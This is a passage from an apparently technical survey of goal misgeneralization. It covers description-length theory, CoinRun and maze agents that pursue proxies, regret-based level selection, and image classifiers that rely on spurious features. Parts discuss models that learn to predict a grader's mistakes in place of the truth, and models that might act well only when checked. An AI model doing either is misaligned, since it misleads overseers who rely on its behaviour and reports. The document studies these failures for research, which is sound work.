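Networks relied most on shape, the intended rule, at intermediate dataset sizes. With more images from the same source, they switched to the combination of watermark and colour, which would fail on unfamiliar watermarks. The switch took more images when there were more patterns, and fewer when shape was less reliable. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can preserve a robust rule in such cases.

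Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can behave similarly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers to predict the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. A general rule estimates the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far and works for any urn. A memorizing rule uses the earlier draws to identify which of the training urns the balls are coming from. It predicts draws from those urns more accurately but requires storing the contents of every one.

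With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers first behaved according to the general rule and later according to the memorizing one, even though training kept generating new sequences. The time before this change grew faster than the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each rule's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, a measure that depends less on the network than a learning curve does. But they fitted three constants to the transformers' behaviour, so the close match between theory and results is less impressive than if they had predicted the results in advance.

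Their formula also suggests that the simple crossover calculation may be too optimistic, because evidence in the formula grows more slowly than the number of examples, in proportion to N raised to a power below 1. If that power were one half, halving the extra correction the proxy needs would quadruple the required number of examples instead of doubling it.

### Graders who make systematic errors

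A grader's predictable mistakes create the same problem as the watermarks, because they favour predicting the grader's verdict, which is the proxy that Friedl and colleagues analysed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call a system that learns this proxy a human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The description-length formula adds an estimate of how much data it takes for such mistakes to matter.

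Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers give up in 1.1 per cent of chats. The engineer usually notices, but wrongly records a fix in 0.1 per cent of all chats. The silence rule then disagrees with the engineer's labels in 1 per cent of chats and the intended rule in 0.1 per cent, while a rule that also predicts the engineer's mistakes never disagrees. As before, the intended rule takes 500 bits more to state than the silence rule. Suppose also that predicting the mistakes takes another 300 bits.

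The intended rule now gives the shortest total description only between about 7,200 and 26,300 chats. Beyond that, predicting the engineer's verdict gives a shorter one. If the mistakes took only 50 extra bits to describe, the intended rule would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would go straight from silence to predicting the engineer's verdict at about 6,800 chats.

Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favors honest answers would tolerate a small enough amount of error. In the two-part formula, this tolerance is a fixed total number of bits, regardless of the dataset's size. With the 300-bit gap, a dataset of a million chats could contain only about 17 predictable mistakes before predicting the engineer took fewer total bits. A company that collects more labels therefore also needs a lower rate of systematic error.

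Random errors are much less harmful because no rule can predict them, so a more complicated rule saves no correction bits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws this distinction for raters, the people whose comparisons of answers are used to train language models. In its example, the raters' condition while working shifts the probability that they prefer one answer from 0.50 to 0.53. Learning this shift would save only about 0.0026 bits per comparison. If describing the shift took 300 bits, the total savings would exceed that after roughly 115,000 comparisons, so a bias too small to notice in a sample could still affect a large training run.

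Experiments with imperfect graders show some of the predicted drift. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports on large language models trained on labels from smaller, less accurate ones. When the difference in size was large, accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before the large model had seen every example once. No example had been repeated by then, so the fall cannot come from memorizing individual examples. The large model was probably learning the small model's errors. On language tasks, the large models recovered part of the difference in accuracy between the small model and a large model trained on true answers. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points.

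However, larger models in these experiments copied fewer of the small model's errors, which suggests that those errors were hard to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that human errors may be easier to imitate, because language models learn from human writing. A model that already predicts people well needs few extra bits of description length to predict a human grader.

Replacing human graders with trained models does not remove the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which score answers in place of people, on comparisons that isolated particular biases. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4 per cent of cases.

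Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, so that people abstain from doubtful judgments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator during training and a description of an ideal evaluator after release. This could separate the evaluator's errors from the intended task, but only if developers can describe those errors.

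### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes an ideal learner that compares all possible rules and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes, each reducing the loss on some examples, and may never reach that rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network whose intended rule depends on whether two inputs differ, while a simpler feature also predicts the label in training. It proves that the simpler feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it. A learner that has settled on a proxy may therefore need more examples to abandon it than the formula predicts.

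Networks can also keep a simple rule longer than theory predicts in cases where the simple rule is the desirable one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studied transformers that had to infer a linear relationship from examples. When the training tasks were varied enough, the transformers never left a general solution for a more accurate but more complicated one, although theory predicts that they eventually should. Limited network capacity or too little training could explain this. Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, saw networks move slowly towards memorization even with many urns.

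For a perfectly correlated proxy, a related theory is more pessimistic than the two-part formula. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner gives each solution a probability and updates it as data arrive. For n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

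(complexity gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n.

The loss gap is how much worse the simple solution fits per example. The complexity gap reflects how much more precisely the network's parameters must be set to implement the complex solution. If the simple solution fits even slightly worse, the loss term eventually dominates and the complex, aligned solution is preferred. If the two fit equally well, only the complexity term remains, and more data strengthens the preference for the simple solution. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles the simple solution's advantage, whereas in the two-part formula it stays at 500 bits.

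Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but cite experiments in which the two behave similarly. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The direct test by Marty and colleagues is also narrow. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating a rule's complexity requires retraining from scratch many times. The theory predicted an abrupt switch between rules, but the trained networks changed gradually, probably because they combined features near the switching point. Each candidate rule used separate features, but a real proxy may share most of its features with the intended goal. That makes it harder to assign each its own complexity. The networks' behaviour also had no effect on their training examples, whereas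 an agent's behaviour does.

### A conjecture about pretraining

How much information it takes to state a rule depends on what the learner already knows. A short instruction can convey a complicated rule to someone who understands its terms. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data similarly stores structure in the network that makes complex rules easier to learn during fine-tuning. They did not test this implication of the theory, since all their networks started from random parameters.

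If pretraining reduced the intended rule's extra description length from 500 bits to 50, the crossover in the 1 per cent example would fall from about 6,200 chats to 620. If it made the intended rule shorter to describe than the proxy, the ideal learner would choose the intended rule even when the proxy never failed in training. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to recognize an environment or predict a grader's mistakes, and the learner would then abandon the intended rule after less data. The theory does not determine which reduction would be larger, so finding out requires experiments that vary pretraining.

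## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary how often goal and proxy come apart

Under the description-length formula, a learner may keep a simple proxy through dozens of failures before the intended rule gives a shorter total description, but agents in small computer games have kept one through thousands of failures. Because a program generates the levels in these games, the experimenter can set α, the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, exactly.

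### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels, and they vary widely in difficulty.

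Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. Each agent was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen. One part of the network, the actor, chose the character's moves, and another, the critic, predicted how much reward would follow. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour, and α was zero.

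For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers saw the same behaviour with ten random seeds.

An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication to check whether the agent was pursuing it, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

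Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the training levels as proxies, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached that wall, it passed through it and kept moving right. The critic, however, predicted the most reward just before the wall, and its predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The policy and the critic, two parts of one network, had thus learned different proxies from the same data.

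The 100,000 training levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. Shah and colleagues used nearly 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many, and their agent still ran to the end of the level. The two studies used different training algorithms and networks, so this is not a controlled comparison. But one would expect this result from the proof for a perfectly correlated proxy, since none of the extra levels separated the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

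They tested this by training more agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20 per cent of levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Even in the 2 per cent case, only some of the levels with a moved coin gave evidence against the proxy. If running right collects more than half of the moved coins by accident, as in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, it missed the coin in fewer than 1 per cent of all training levels.

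The new levels did not have to cover every coin position. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. However, they used much more new data. Because they moved the coin in steps of a tenth of the level's length, it was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

An agent may still learn the proxy even when the goal and proxy differ in a large share of training levels. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. To their surprise, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The mouse probably lost little reward by going to the corner, since the cheese was always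 nearby. So it matters how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy in these levels, as well as how common they are.

### When a proxy is good enough for the optimizer

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε (the optimizer's tolerance) of the best possible. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended reward by more than C. Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of levels after release are distinguishing.

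Write V(π) for the average intended reward of a policy π, and V* for the best achievable average. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy after release and satisfies both

V_train(π) ≥ V*_train − ε

and

V_release(π) < V*_release − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. As in the help-desk example, its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After release, it loses more than C in a fraction β of levels. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy's average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 after release.

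When α is positive but no larger than ε, the data contain evidence against the proxy, and a perfect optimizer would use it. The system keeps the proxy only because training stops before removing the small loss it causes. Better optimization, or giving more weight to the rare levels, can then help, but neither can help when the data contain no such levels.

Theorem 1 shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can count as near-optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the theorem, so it does not predict how often training will find such a policy. They ran experiments to investigate this.

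### Three grid worlds

In the experiments, the agent is a mouse in one of three kinds of 13-by-13 maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels from two generators, one that produced ordinary levels and one that produced mostly distinguishing levels. They mixed the two in proportions from α = 0.00001 to α = 0.1, and also trained agents with α set to 0 and to 1.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in standard training |
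|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1 per cent |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10 per cent |

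Standard training here means domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. Below the shares in the last column, the agents did badly in distinguishing levels. They still earned high rewards in ordinary levels, so they had not become incompetent. In distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

These agents encountered many counterexamples to the proxy. Each update used 256 new levels and 128 steps in each, so a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.01, about 16,000 of those levels came from the distinguishing generator, but the mouse still went to the corner. By the elimination arithmetic, about 300 levels in total would probably have been enough to rule out the proxy.

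Because every update uses fresh levels, longer training also means more data from the same distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by extending standard training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion in the dish maze, where it had done best. The extra steps helped slightly overall. At α = 0.001 the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing, but at lower values of α the returns diminished.

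More of the same data might still work at the lower shares. At α = 0.001, 200 million steps included about 1,600 distinguishing levels, which was too few, while 1.5 billion included about 12,000. At α = 0.0001, even the longest run included only about 1,200. The number of distinguishing levels may therefore matter more than their share. But if an agent needs around 12,000 of them, training at α = 0.00001 would require about 150 billion steps, or 750 times the original run.

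### Why 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels removed most of the misgeneralization, while in the corner maze it took about 10 per cent. Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0 and 2 per cent, so CoinRun may also have a threshold, at a lower share. The games, networks and measures of success also differed, and no one has run a comparison that isolates the cause of the difference.

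One likely factor, based on an experiment in the dish maze, is how prominent the proxy is in what the agent sees. The mouse received the maze as a stack of grids, each showing where one thing was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had marked the cheese in one grid but repeated the dish in six, to encourage the mouse to follow the dish. When they marked the dish only once, standard training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Each additional copy made misgeneralization more likely, although the reward and the levels were the same. The thresholds of 1, 2 and 10 per cent therefore apply to particular combinations of game and network, and there is no reason to expect any of them to hold elsewhere.

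In other experiments, too, agents' preferences among visible features varied with the set-up. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests it had learned to pursue the colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Shape usually had more influence than colour on what the agents pursued later.

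An agent's earlier training matters too. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent that has already learned a proxy may therefore need more examples that distinguish the proxy from the goal than an agent that sees such examples from the start.

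### Choosing levels by regret

If distinguishing levels are too rare, a designer needs to identify them before adding more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find them that doesn't require knowing the proxy. The method uses *regret*, the difference between the highest reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets there. An adversary (a search procedure in these experiments) looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels.

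A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible when the cheese is there, so its regret is close to zero. When the cheese is somewhere else, a better mouse could have reached it, so regret is high and the adversary selects the level. The mouse encounters more and more of these levels in training until it learns to go to the cheese.

Regret works better for this purpose than low reward. If walls enclose the cheese, every mouse gets zero reward, but regret is also zero because no mouse could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary select levels for low reward in the corner maze, then for most values of α about 80 per cent of the levels it stored were impossible, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The agents trained this way did not learn to solve even ordinary levels.

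Theorem 2 describes the ideal version. Let G(π) be the regret of policy π under the distribution of levels that is worst for it. If training brings G(π) to within ε of the lowest achievable value, then

V_release(π) ≥ V*_release − ε

for every possible distribution of levels after release. The proof is short. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one it meets after release. The share α does not appear in the guarantee, because the adversary chooses its own distribution.

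The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce every level that might occur after release and that the reward is correct in all of them. It also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable, and the agent has no incentive to reduce its regret in easier levels below that amount.

Real adversaries only approximate the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels for further training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from ones the adversary had already found, but not from ordinary levels.

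In the corner maze, every version of the method prevented misgeneralization at α = 0.01, where standard training failed. When ACCEL used exact regret, computed by solving each maze, it was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested. The lowest share was 0.00001, or about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million sampled. Training took roughly twice as long as with the standard method because the adversary needs extra trial runs to estimate regret.

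Exact regret can rarely be computed outside toy problems, so it was estimated as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average there. In the keys maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. Distinguishing levels there contain few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high reward by luck. The adversary then underestimates the achievable reward, and therefore the regret, and passes over these levels. ACCEL's greater flexibility seems to have made the problem worse by letting the adversary optimize further for its faulty estimates.

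The adversaries also did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. With estimated regret, the simpler adversary was the least robust, since it could store only levels that had been sampled. Even successful agents sometimes had blind spots, positions where they failed to reach the cheese.

### Information from outside the training levels

When α was zero, the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, so the main versions of the method had none to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL to make edits that moved the cheese to a random square or changed the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the intended goal.

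This success is consistent with the proof that same-distribution data cannot break an exact tie, because the edits changed the distribution of training levels. The designers let the edits move the cheese, and the game supplied a correct reward for each edited level. If the edits could only have moved walls, the tie would have remained.

A person can also tell the system which goal is intended. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and proposed two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin, which gave the algorithm a single bit of information. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70 per cent of moved coins. An agent that instead maximized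 the average of the two rewards, which required no human choice, collected 65.42 per cent.

One bit was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, which required levels where the coin and the wall were apart. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how much this narrowing depends on CoinRun's simplicity. The improved agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

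Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of the person. They trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, stopped two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 records of its behaviour. They told the model that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese and asked how the mouse might fail to do so in other settings. In 80 per cent of queries, the response included the problem that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. The researchers set aside other possible problems that the model listed, such as larger mazes and moving walls.

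They next ran the mouse in mazes with randomly placed cheese and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its paths. They used these judgments to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. For the final third of training, they returned the mouse to the original mazes and replaced the game's own reward with the reward model's scores.

The mouse then did better in fully random mazes for seven of the ten cheese region sizes tested, with the largest gain at size 4. It did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The reward model may well have favoured cheese over corners, but in the original mazes going to either one earned the same score, and better judgments from the language model would not have changed that.

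Nait El Barj and Sautory avoided training directly on the random mazes because they wanted to imitate cases where designers cannot change the training environment or obtain rewards in a new one. If designers can do both, adding the new mazes to training is simpler.

The experiment also suggests that a supervisor does not have to be able to do the task itself. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of 100 cases, but solved only 10 per cent of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. The gap is smaller than it looks because half of the 100 paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

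### From small agents to large models

All of these agents learned a single game starting from random parameters, so nothing in their training could have indicated that people care about coins and not about walls. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so a few distinguishing examples, or a plain instruction, might be enough where a mouse agent needed thousands of examples. A large model could also represent proxies that these agents could not, such as acting well only when someone is likely to check. Experiments with small agents cannot show which of these differences matters more.

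Langosco and colleagues used one network design throughout, as did Abdel Sadek and colleagues, so neither study provides evidence about the effect of adding parameters, including whether a larger network would need a larger or smaller α. In terms of Theorem 1, a larger network might reach a lower ε, which would rule out proxies that remain possible for a smaller one, but its inductive bias might also change.

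The experiments also do not show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. In each game, the researchers chose the proxy in advance, so they could calculate α. Developers of a large model do not have a list of the proxies it might learn, and α can differ for each one.

Regret-based selection partly avoids this problem because the adversary does not need such a list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare situations where an agent goes wrong. But the adversary must also estimate how well a better agent could have done. That was hard in a maze with three chests, and would be much harder for a task like running a company's help desk.

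## Classifier experiments that add only parameters or only more of the same data

The reinforcement learning experiments left open whether a larger network would have dropped the proxy sooner. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of many sizes on the same pictures. They found that, under one common training method, larger classifiers relied more on the spurious feature. "Overparameterization" means giving a model more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

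### Birds and faces

The experiments used two datasets. Researchers made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The spurious feature is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

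These rare images are the distinguishing examples, but they barely affect average accuracy. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would be more than 99 per cent accurate. Researchers therefore use *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the classifier gets wrong most often.

For the faces, Sagawa and colleagues trained a small image network at widths from 1 to 96. For the birds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, turned its output into anywhere from 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained only a final layer on those.

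Plain training minimizes the average loss over all examples. It gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size, below 50 per cent on the faces and about 56 per cent on the birds, where guessing would give 50. Average accuracy meanwhile rose above 95 per cent.

They then upweighted the rare groups so that every group counted equally in the loss. This helped small classifiers a great deal. The narrowest face network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4 per cent, and the best bird classifier, with 90 random features, reached 73.4 per cent. Neither fitted all its training examples. Larger classifiers fitted every training example, including the rare ones, but their worst-group accuracy on new images fell below 40 per cent for the faces and was at most 57.6 per cent for the birds.

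### How a large classifier absorbs the exceptions

A simulation by Sagawa and colleagues shows why size and weighting interact. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the 3,000 training examples, so a rule that uses only that feature gets 300 wrong. The intended feature is much noisier. The stated noise levels imply that a rule using only the intended feature gets about 16 per cent wrong, or roughly 480.

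A small classifier cannot memorize individual examples, so it will make some errors. In plain training, the spurious rule makes fewer errors, so the classifier learns it. With upweighting, the exceptions make up half the total weight. The spurious rule then has a weighted error of 50 per cent, against 16 per cent for the intended rule, so the classifier learns the intended rule.

A large classifier can follow either rule and memorize the examples that rule gets wrong, using details unique to each one, such as random specks in a photograph. Both solutions then fit the training data perfectly. Upweighting hardly matters any more, because multiplying a loss close to zero leaves it close to zero. Inductive bias therefore determines which solution the classifier learns, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the one that memorizes fewer examples. Here that is the solution based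 on the spurious rule, which has 300 exceptions, compared with 480 for the intended rule.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers, where training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. Memorizing an example makes the weights larger. The weights needed to fit the data using the spurious rule therefore grow with the number of exceptions, while those needed using the noisy intended rule grow with the total number of examples. If exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001, and some conditions on the noise hold, a large enough classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. In one such case, an upweighted classifier with no spare features for memorizing misclassifies less than a quarter.

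The simulation results matched this account's predictions. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, a classifier using the spurious rule would have had to memorize 1,500 examples, and larger classifiers now did better on the worst group. Larger classifiers also did better on that group when they replaced the spurious feature with noise.

In this simulation, though, the spurious feature fits the training source better than the intended one, so the result is weak evidence about goals that fit almost equally well. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a simulated task in which the intended feature predicts every label. The spurious feature agrees with only 90 per cent of labels, but a classifier learns it sooner because it is five times as strong in the input.

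When the examples had no unique details, the classifier first learned the spurious feature. The remaining loss on the exceptions then pushed it towards the intended feature, and it became accurate on both groups. When each example also had its own random noise, the classifier used the noise to memorize the exceptions. This brought the loss to zero, so training no longer moved the classifier towards the intended feature. The share of exceptions was the same in both cases, and only the opportunity to memorize them differed.

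Memorizing does harm when the memorized examples could have corrected the model's rule, but it is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues also show a model that learns the right rule and then memorizes random errors in its training data, with almost no effect on its predictions for new examples.

### Signs of memorization in trained networks

Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorization on the real bird images. They estimated how much the network's probability for an example's correct label would drop if that example were left out of training. The drop was larger for birds on the unusual background, which suggests that the network had stored those images individually.

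*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) located some of this storage. The network correctly classified 70 per cent of the training images of waterbirds on land but only 57 per cent of new ones. For birds on their usual background, the two figures differed by less than 1.5 points. Disabling up to three of the network's internal channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the rare groups and by at most about 2 on the common groups. Accuracy on new images from the rare groups stayed fairly stable. In *FairDropout* (2025), disabling the units most responsible for memorized rare examples improved worst-group accuracy on new images in about 75 per cent of cases.

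Memorization cannot fully explain the behaviour of the network that You and colleagues studied, because it misclassified 30 per cent of the waterbirds on land even in training. Some exceptions were too few to affect the average loss much, as with the help-desk assistant that fails one customer in a thousand.

### Better results from less data

If a network learns the spurious rule because few examples violate it, one remedy is to delete examples that follow it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in the face dataset to the size of the smallest, which left about 5,500 of the 162,770 images. A large network trained on these reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the best upweighted network trained on all the images. Average accuracy was about the same. When trained on the reduced dataset, larger networks did better than smaller ones on the worst group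 as well as on average.

The smaller dataset contained the same 1,387 blond men, but their share had risen from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. So for classifiers that can memorize, the share of exceptions can matter more than their number. A toy example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) supports this. Deleting common examples led the classifier to the intended feature, whereas upweighting worked only if training stopped early enough.

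Bayat and colleagues tested another remedy, which keeps all the images. They trained two networks on different halves of the data and checked each on the half it had not seen, where it could not have memorized the answers. They then trained a final classifier with more emphasis on the examples these networks got wrong. On the faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.3 per cent under plain training to 89.9 per cent, although nobody had specified which feature was spurious. The original images therefore contained enough information to learn the intended rule, but plain training had failed to use it.

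### Why another study found no harm from size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that larger models never reduced performance on the worst group and sometimes improved it. They trained several families of standard image networks, of different depths and widths, on the bird and face images. They also trained versions of the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words predict contradiction.

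Most of the disagreement comes from the weighting. Pham and colleagues used only plain training, and Sagawa and colleagues had also found no harm from size under plain training. Size does harm under upweighting, which gives small classifiers good worst-group accuracy but does not do the same for larger ones. When Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with random features of bird images under plain training, worst-group accuracy stayed around 50 per cent beyond 1,000 features, much as in the original experiment.

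In networks that started from random parameters, size made no difference to worst-group error. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the 152-layer version had a worst-group error on the birds about 18 per cent lower than the 18-layer version. Larger pretrained versions of BERT also did better on MultiNLI, but pretrained networks did not improve with size on the faces. A larger pretrained network has more parameters and has also learned more from the pretraining data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of adding parameters.

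Architecture matters too. In the bird experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, classifiers of every size received the output of the same fixed network. Extra random features gave them more capacity to memorize but no new information about the bird. Pham and colleagues enlarged the whole network, so it could also learn to recognize birds better, which is the possible benefit of size noted in the help-desk example.

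LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of model size also depends on the balance between labels, which neither earlier study had examined. Balancing labels means training on equal numbers of, say, blond and non-blond people, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy where they fitted the training data perfectly, and up to 40 points where they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

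Whether deleting images helped depended on whether it removed the exceptions. It helped on the face dataset, where deleting images of non-blond people removed no blond men. On the bird dataset, deleting landbird images hurt because it also removed most of the few showing landbirds over water. Showing images of blond people more often, instead of deleting others, made worst-group accuracy collapse in long training runs. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the few rare images repeatedly shown to the network.

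| Study | What grew | Training | Worst-group accuracy with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Width of a face network; random features of birds | Plain | Poor throughout |
| Sagawa and colleagues | The same | Rare groups upweighted | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues | Whole networks with random starting parameters | Plain | Flat |
| Pham and colleagues | Whole pretrained networks | Plain | Rose on birds and MultiNLI, flat on faces |
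| LaBonte and colleagues | Whole pretrained networks | Labels suitably balanced | Generally rose |

### Classifiers that model the whole input

All of these classifiers estimate the probability of each label given the input. A *generative classifier* instead estimates how probable the whole input would be under each label, then chooses the label that best accounts for it, allowing for how common each label is. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two kinds on five datasets, training every classifier from scratch.

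Increasing a standard classifier from 50 to 152 layers did not improve results on the bird images or on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the test images come from a hospital absent from training. On satellite images, a 101-layer network did better than a 50-layer one, but adding more layers did not help further.

Larger generative classifiers did better on the satellite images and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments and the spurious feature is mention of particular demographic groups. On Camelyon17, however, a classifier 5.5 times smaller was significantly more accurate at the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on limited data. So extra parameters do not reliably help even when a classifier models the whole input, although the generative classifiers beat the standard ones on all five shifted tests. On the birds, the generative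 classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4 per cent, against 32.2 per cent for plain training.

To see why the generative approach can help, suppose that 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. In a picture of a waterbird over land, the background is 19 times as probable for a landbird as for a waterbird. Suppose the bird's shape is 1,000 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the labels are equally common, and shape and background are independent given the label, the generative classifier favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1.

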